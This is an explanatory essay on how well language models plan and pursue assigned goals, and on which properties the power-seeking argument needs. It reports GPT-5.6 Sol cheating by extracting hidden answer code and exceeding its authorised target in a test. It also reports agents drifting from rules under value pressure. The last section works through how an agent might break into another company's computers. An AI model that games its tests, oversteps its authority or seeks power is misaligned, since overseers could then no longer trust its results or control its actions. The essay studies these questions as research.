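In *PlanBench* (2022), Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and others at Arizona State University objected that most claims about language models' planning relied on common-sense tasks. A model that produces a good travel itinerary may have planned it or recalled the many itineraries in its training text. They therefore tested models on formal problems of the type used in planning competitions, and even the best models of the time performed poorly.

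Researchers also replaced names such as "stack" and "block" in these problems with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, a search program built for such problems, because it never uses the meanings of the words. Early language models solved almost none of the renamed problems, and some solved none at all. Several papers concluded that language models cannot plan and only match patterns in text.

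In 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length in text before it answers. *ACPBench* (2024) tested o1 and 22 other language models on seven kinds of reasoning that efficient planning requires. The researchers also trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on these tasks, and it then performed about as well as the large models. A good score may therefore depend a lot on practice with similar problems.

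### Planning scores in 2026

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains, to keep them from relying on recalled solutions. These problems are far harder than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had to write out the whole plan without tools.

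| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

These results, which include those of a Google model from early 2026, refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least if planning means producing valid plans for new problems. Much stronger models have come out since. Corrêa and colleagues think the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from OpenAI training GPT-5 specifically for problems that require reasoning.

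Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead comes from two domains with repetitive action patterns, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 problems and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems to Gemini's 156. It solved nearly twice as many problems about planetary rovers and did better at Sokoban. It ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

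Every model that had solved anything still solved fewer problems with random names, so the meanings of words help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a renamed domain from its structure, for instance by noticing that pushing objects around a grid was Sokoban. It did this in four domains and never in the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group.

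The models also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step would get a 200-step plan right only 13% of the time. But a long plan isn't always hard to find. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up, as the six-step plan above does. This method works for any number of blocks and takes at most four actions per block. It requires great accuracy but very little search. Finding the *shortest* plan is much harder, and classical planners are still decisively better at it.

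### Time horizons

A formal problem lists every possible action and its exact effects, which real work rarely does. The best-known measurements of longer, more realistic tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve for each agent:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

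Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. The number $\alpha$ is higher for more capable agents, and $\beta$ sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. An agent's time horizon is the $t$ at which $p(t)$ is 50%, or another chosen rate, such as 80%.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 55 minutes for 50% success and 20 minutes for 80%. The curve through these two points has a $\beta$ of about 0.95 and predicts that the model would complete 28% of tasks that take a person 110 minutes.

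*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that horizons double about every seven months, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative.

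By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The coding agent with a week-long job, one of the seven test systems, is therefore no longer hypothetical.

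A forty-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people forty hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because an experienced employee who knew the project would be faster. An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length can still be much more likely to succeed on some tasks of that length than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

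The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks included 31 rated at eight hours or more for people, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data assuming more uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

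Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor also needn't increase its difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were barely easier for the models than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

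### What goes into a high score

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Doing such a task is more like carrying out a plan than doing many short jobs is, but an agent can succeed at it for several reasons besides looking ahead.

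Knowledge can reduce how much a model needs to plan. METR notes that agents often write a program in one go where a person would look things up and try several versions. A task may take a person four hours because they have to learn an unfamiliar tool, while a model that already knows the tool may hardly need to plan. Memory also helps, because an agent that forgets which fixes it has tried will repeat them.

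An agent may also complete longer tasks by avoiding mistakes and recovering from them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, so its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is then about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes, close to the 20 that METR measured. If the model is right, an agent could raise its 50% horizon from 55 minutes to 40 hours by cutting its failure rate per minute by a factor of about 44, without getting any better at comparing distant outcomes.

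A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, so they only had to carry out the plans. The effect appeared in models that answered without first reasoning at length, but Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn. Prompting a model to reconsider doesn't always help, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

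Tools can even do the planning. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six language models translate goals written by video game testers into PDDL for a classical planner. All six translated correctly more than 92% of the time. Such a system would turn ordinary English into valid plans, but the language model would do none of the search.

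The two kinds of test measure different mixtures of abilities. The models in Corrêa and colleagues' study had to write an entire plan without seeing the result of any step, so they couldn't recover from a mistake after acting on it. METR's agents could run their code, read the error messages and try again. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

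With few exceptions, both tests also rely on goals that a program can check, and models do worse when a program can't check the goal. When METR had models design AI evaluations for its own use, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", though, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Blocksworld problems state the goal, but someone designing a good evaluation has to work out what a good one would be.

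The gap also appears at OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) said in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI reported that agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both can be true, since an agent can complete some long tasks and fail many shorter ones, but the November figure suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on this work.

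*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam had to infer the METR figures from a general index of model capability, and some tasks that employees delegate may be impossible for anyone. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, given how the models did on METR's and Epoch's own work.

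### Competence at assigned goals

Scorpion Maidu can find plans with hundreds of steps, but nobody worries that it has goals of its own. It does nothing until someone gives it a problem, and if the goal is changed to a different tower, it plans for that one instead. Solving the same problem shows only that a language model can reach a goal someone has set. METR's tests also begin with instructions and end when the agent finishes or runs out of its allowance, so even a very long time horizon isn't evidence that the agent would start a project of its own.

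The score doesn't fully show what an agent pursues *during* a task either. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Finding the code took skill, but the model used that skill to get its answer accepted rather than to solve the problem as intended.

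More capable models don't necessarily exceed their authority more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built after the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one company's test of its own models, but it shows that a model can become better at planning and less inclined to overreach at the same time. The test gave both models a task, so it doesn't show what either would do without one.

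## How far language models pursue the goals they are given

A model that can plan well may use only part of that ability on a task. Goal pursuit propensity is how fully a system uses its abilities to reach a given goal. It is harder to measure than planning competence, because no program can check how much better the model could have done if it had used its abilities fully.

Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues propose a way around this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They test a model on the separate parts of a task, calculate from the results how well it could do the whole task, and compare this with how well it actually does:

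$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of ability}-\text{random performance}}$$

Each term is an average over many runs. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average of 14 cm, a model that used its full ability would average 18 cm, and the model actually averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 0.75. Here are that model (A) and three others:

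| Model | Random | Full use of ability | Actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good at measuring, but a little careless | 14 cm | 18 cm | 17 cm | 0.75 |
| B: bad at measuring, but does its best | 14 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |
| C: good at measuring, but doesn't bother | 14 cm | 18 cm | 14 cm | 0 |
| D: better than its test results suggested | 14 cm | 16 cm | 17 cm | 1.5 |

Model B builds a shorter tower than model A but gets a higher score because the score corrects for ability. Model D's score is above 1, which can only mean that the tests underestimated its ability. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not correct for ability, so a less capable system that uses its full ability can get the same score as a more capable one that uses only part of it.

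### The block-building tests

The blocks in these tests are between 5 and 10 cm tall. In some tasks the model has to measure their heights. The measurements are noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, but the model can take any number of them, so it can get more accurate results by putting in more effort. If it measures a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each, it will get them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. If it measures each block ten times and averages the results, the error rate falls to less than 1%.

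There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, plus building a requested pair of towers |
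| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

In the two tasks that involve building equal towers, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply to the model had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To estimate a model's full ability at the first task, the researchers recorded its errors when it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of its towers over 10,000 simulations was the model's "full use of ability".

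Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models performed below their own abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, and their remaining shortfall could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It went ahead without them, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

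A model could score high without performing well. No model did the larger plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers about as well within that task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the whole job, but did no better than the other models on the larger task.

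The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With a few exceptions among the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on two simpler measures of persistence: how often a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, and how many measurements it took when there was no limit. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait of each model, at least in this small blocks environment.

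Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far worse than it would have if it had fully used its abilities. The researchers tested this on only one model and one task.

These tests cover only goals stated in the prompt, and every task except the falling tower involves at most five blocks. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. The models tested are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the measurements on the models of 2026, although other studies have tested how persistently newer models pursue a goal and whether they stick to it.

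### Low effort, missing skill or another goal

A model may score low even when it is trying, because it can do each part of a task but does not know how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, such as measuring before building. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

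A model may also do worse on a larger task because it handles long texts badly. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do all the parts one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length was not the main cause.

The estimate of ability also depends on effort, because it comes from the model's performance. Suppose model A is just as careless when estimating a single block's height as when building a tower. The simulation will then put its full ability at 17 cm instead of 18, and its score will rise from 0.75 to 1, which indicates full commitment. The method assumes that short tasks require less commitment than long ones, which is plausible but may not hold for every model.

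Low scores can also come from a different goal, since developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be only partly committed to building a tall tower because it is fully committed to being brief. A high score may also reflect another goal that requires the same actions. If the tests are good, a coding agent whose only goal is to pass them will use all its ability and appear fully committed to making working software.

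One way to separate these explanations is to remove one possible cause of failure at a time. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for long, repetitive jobs. Agents had to search three software projects for a set number of items, between 10 and 100, that matched a description. A program counted how many different valid items each agent submitted. Finding a single item was fairly easy, so agents that found too few probably didn't fail because the items were too hard.

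The researchers ran the same model, GPT-5.4, in two software frameworks and with different kinds of help:

| Help for the agent | Jobs completed, first framework | Jobs completed, second framework |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 17% |
| It can't stop before reaching the target | 47% | 22% |
| It can't stop early, and a program tracks its searches and submissions | 69% | 78% |

Preventing the agents from stopping early helped a little, but many kept resubmitting items. Most of the improvement came from a program that kept track of the work for them, which suggests that the main problem was losing track of progress rather than giving up. In a second set of jobs, which involved small edits and checks, preventing early stopping didn't help at all. No agent completed a job without the tracking program or some other form of memory.

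Commercial coding agents did better on shorter jobs but had similar trouble with long ones. Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) each found 100 items in only three of nine attempts. Adding a checklist to the instructions did not help. Both models are well behind the best current ones.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) also prevented agents from stopping, this time on difficult computer security tasks. The agents achieved more when they had to continue, so they had been stopping too early, but the gains soon shrank. A DeepSeek model's average gain fell from 1.57 points in turns 101 to 200 to 0.04 in turns 501 to 600. Once this model started trying to stop repeatedly, it had usually run out of useful ideas, and in 96% of cases it made no further progress before its next memory summary or the end of the run.

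Results on ordinary computer work are similar. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), models fully completed between 5% and 14% of 108 long tasks and partly completed at least half. They failed more often because they forgot a requirement, relied on incomplete information or didn't check the result than because they did nothing. A count of failures can't show whether not checking was due to carelessness or a missing skill.

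### The right goal on the wrong map

Another way to tell whether a model is pursuing its goal is to find out what it believes about its situation. A model that moves away from its goal may not be pursuing it, or may be mistaken about the way there. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated mazes.

One experiment tested a language model on mazes of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six densities of walls. The model tried ten mazes of each kind, ten times each. It could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. In the smallest mazes, 97% of its moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79% in the largest. The share fell from 100% in mazes without walls to 67% in the densest mazes.

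This decline could mean that the model was less committed in harder mazes or that it was less able. So the researchers trained a classifier to decode from the model's internal activity what it represented as being on each square. The classifier was right about roughly 70% of squares. Even in the largest mazes, it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if this decoded map had been accurate.

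On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The share was 88% in mazes with few walls but only 37% in the densest ones, where most of the mistakes remain unexplained. The mistakes that the map does explain resemble those of Levine's delivery drone, which pursued a harmless goal with a faulty map.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Some wrong moves will fit any map by chance, since two of the four directions can be equally good in an open space. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one (87% against 82.5%), so the decoded map is not an exact record of how the model represented the maze. When the researchers altered single layers of the network at the positions where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change, so the model may not have been using the map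 in the form they found.

The researchers could also read some of the model's plans. A classifier predicted the model's next move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66% of the time afterward. Predictions of the next five moves were more accurate before the reasoning, though only 7% of those got all five right (chance would give 0.1%). Reasoning seems to have shifted the model's focus from the whole route to the next step.

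*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a model acts on an internal representation of its current goal. The researchers asked a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, to write programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They found 122 attention heads, parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text, whose output indicated which step came next. Three tokens before the model began to write a step, they could use this output to produce a correct description of the step more than 90% of the time. When they copied the output into a run in another programming language, the model carried out the same step in that language up to 96% of the time, counting partial successes.

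The model's design prevents it from carrying such a state forward unchanged through a long text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps rereading the task description, compares it with what it has written so far, and works out what remains. As evidence, they switched the model to a different step halfway through by changing what the heads read from the description. If they are right, the model's goal is only as stable as its reading of the text, so a long text containing evidence of another goal could change what it pursues.

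### Goal drift over long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal as a task goes on. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent was instructed either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never directly told it to change. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

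When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Drift fell greatly in all four models when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drifted the most toward lower emissions, with scores above 0.9, and the clearer instructions reduced their drift by a larger proportion than that of the weaker models. Some of the drift may therefore have come from a reasonable interpretation of the job, since a human fund manager would also pay attention to worried investors.

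The agent in a harder version had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to minimizing emissions. In 240 runs with up to 64 trading periods before the switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the goal after only 16 periods. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

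Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the first phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text caused much less drift, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they filled the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

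*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, and with even clearer instructions, the newer models drifted slightly at most in 30 steps. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning continued the drift. The reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

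Some models acted on the goal but failed to reach it. After taking over from GPT-4o mini in the version where the goal changed, they invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, although their instructions were to use the whole budget. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but it could also be a lack of competence in working out what the goal required.

In another test, the agent received conflicting instructions. The developer told it to maximize profit, and the user told it to minimize emissions. GPT-5.1 always followed the developer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user. Neither model had drifted from its goal under pressure from news and emails. This type of test measures whose goal a model adopts, but provides little evidence of how hard the model then pursues it.

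Agents can also depart from instructions because of values they acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then twelve programming requests, while comments in the code argued against the rule. In one experiment, the rule required GPT-5 mini to make a payment service faster by skipping a security check, and the comments argued for security. By the ninth request, the model was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, the model showed no such drift.

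GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a rule requiring them to put passwords directly into the code, which is bad security practice. Many employers would welcome that, but Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker who could edit the code might exploit this tendency by inventing security concerns. Under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in a more worrying direction and sometimes broke a rule requiring it to anonymise users' data.

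All these agents would score low on a measure of obedience because they changed course. Those scores would not show that they lacked persistence, since GPT-5 mini stuck to security even when its instructions favoured speed. Comparing how often the model broke each rule and its opposite reveals the other goal, because a model that was merely careless or easily influenced should have broken both about equally often.

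### Systematic and incoherent failures

A model that fails because it pursues another goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time. A model that loses track of what it is doing may fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask which kind of failure is likely as AI improves. They divide a model's errors into two parts:

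$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". Suppose several machines each have to put exactly 100 litres of water into a tank, and each tries twice:

| Litres in the two attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
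|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 85 and 105 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 0.8 |
| 99 and 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both groups were about equally accurate.

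Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or slightly more so on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM, in the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the experiments can't support this. Variance can account for most of a system's error even when the system errs very little, as with a machine that should pour 100 litres but pours 99 or 101. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small model that always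 makes the same arithmetic mistake has a large bias but no wrong goal.

A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would name their measure more precisely. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially of superintelligent AI. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" but keeps the prediction about industrial accidents.

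The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests an alternative explanation for the finding about long reasoning, which is that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

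The tests also gave the models little opportunity to show a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded what these tasks required. They expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable if rewards are badly chosen. Their results therefore don't predict how often a model will pursue a goal that its training rewarded by mistake, such as passing a test by any available means.

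A system can also become less coherent in the ordinary sense as it becomes more powerful. One commenter on RobertM's post gave the example of Google, which is probably less coordinated now than when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more. Advanced AI agents that are often disorganised could still be effective enough to be dangerous when they pursue a wrong goal.

### Pursuing an assigned goal too far

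More persistence doesn't always produce better results. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on shorter and longer examples of computer work. Those trained on the longest examples recovered best from problems, but they also tended to continue after they had solved a task. In several runs, an agent wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. On one task, the success rate fell from five in eight attempts to three. That difference is too small to mean much without the written records of what went wrong.

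An agent can also reach its goal by means that its users would not accept. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require people to pursue their goals only partially. It is good to make money, for example, but not by fraud. Their score can't detect the use of unacceptable means, since nothing in the block-building tasks was forbidden. If a model found a way to read the hidden block heights, its towers would improve and its score would rise, perhaps above 1.

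To detect whether an agent will exceed its authority, a test has to offer it a forbidden shortcut, as OpenAI did in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer who wants agents to work hard within limits therefore has to measure their effort separately from their compliance with those limits.

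## Which property each step of the power-seeking argument needs

An agent that works hard on its task may also gain by exceeding its authority, and anyone making the power-seeking argument has to explain when it would do so. Carlsmith's 2021 version relied mainly on agents that plan and understand how power could help them. Carlsmith's 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, lists seven conditions instead. Four are about how the AI acts, two are about what it wants, and one is about whether seeking power is its best option overall. Carlsmith calls harmful and unintended power-seeking "going rogue".

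The essay's 2024 forerunner, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, criticises arguments that move quickly from "goal-directedness", "coherence" or "consequentialism" to the conclusion that an AI would try to take over the world.

### Having a plan and acting on it

The coding agent with a week-long job might be able to finish sooner by breaking into another company's computers and running its tests there. To do this, it must be able to plan, which means searching for sequences of actions, comparing them by some standard and carrying one out. The strongest models clearly have a good deal of this ability.

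The agent's behaviour must also be plan-driven, meaning that its planning produces what it does in this case. A model might write an excellent break-in plan on request, yet choose each of its own commands by imitating what programmers usually type at that point. The 2021 definition of agentic planning already required a system to use its plans, but the 2025 essay lists the ability to plan and the use of plans separately. Consequentialist cognition matters here because the agent must decide to start the break-in based on what it forecasts the break-in will achieve.

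The agent then has to stick to its plan. If it finds a weakness in the other company's network but then reads a bug report and spends the rest of the week on the bug, the break-in never happens. Carlsmith compares this to resolving to go to the gym every day and not going. This condition requires goal-directedness, since a single goal should predict the agent's actions for as long as the plan lasts. A five-minute theft requires little goal-directedness, but a scheme that takes months would have to survive the kind of goal drift that Arike and colleagues measured in their simulated investment fund.

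The agent also has to think of the break-in, and none of the four properties ensures that it will. A chess program has all four, but it only searches over chess moves. To think of a break-in, an AI needs a broad world model and a search that isn't limited to the usual options.

An AI might fail to consider a rogue plan because the plan is so unattractive to it. Someone fetching a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to secure it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. But an AI might also overlook a plan it would have liked, as a sociopath who would willingly rob an elderly neighbour might never think of doing so. Carlsmith worries more about relying on this kind of oversight, because people would then be safe only while a superintelligent AI kept making mistakes by its own standards.

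### What the AI wants, and by when

The agent has a reason to break in only if it cares at least a little about some result that the extra computers would help achieve. This outcome-focused motivation is not one of the four properties.

The agent doesn't have to value the result for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants only to act in ways a hypothetical judge would approve of. The judge doesn't exist, so its approval isn't an outcome in the world. But if the judge would tell the AI to cure a disease, the AI has a reason to want laboratories and money.

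An AI that follows instructions is a less clear case. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay in Carlsmith's series, compares it to someone who refuses to lie now even though refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Such an AI chooses actions that follow its instructions, and doesn't try to maximize instruction-following over time. If it were told to grow a company for five years, it would pursue growth persistently, but only because it was instructed to. Another copy with different instructions would have no goal involving the company. Even so, the first copy has some reason to seek power, and the harder it pursues growth, the more it could gain from a loophole in its other instructions.

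The AI must also care about results far enough ahead. If the coding agent has only ten minutes to finish, it may not have time to break in anywhere, however useful the extra computers would be. How far ahead is enough depends on how quickly the AI could gain power and use it. METR's "time horizon" measures an agent's ability, which is separate from how far ahead it cares about results. An agent could finish forty hours' worth of human work in an afternoon without caring what happens tomorrow.

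### Whether seeking power is the best option

An AI that meets all these conditions has some reason to seek power, but it may have stronger reasons not to. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an employee could hack into her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live in another country under a false identity. Besides her chance of success, four attitudes matter:

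- **Ambition** ($A$) is how much she wants the money, given the life she would have to lead afterwards.
- **Inhibition** ($I$) is how much she objects to the lying and stealing.
- **Failure aversion** ($F$) is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, especially one that ends in her arrest.
- **Satisfaction** ($S$) is how good her best honest option is, which here means keeping her job.

If these simply add up, and $p$ is her chance of success, she will steal when

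$$p\,(A-I)-(1-p)\,F>S$$

To illustrate how the parts interact, suppose $A$ is 60, $I$ is 20, $F$ is 50 and $S$ is 10. These numbers are invented. Carlsmith gives no formula and doesn't assume that an AI would calculate this strictly.

| Situation | Value of trying to steal | Value of her job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | −5 | 10 | Keeps her job |
| 90% chance of success | 31 | 10 | Steals |
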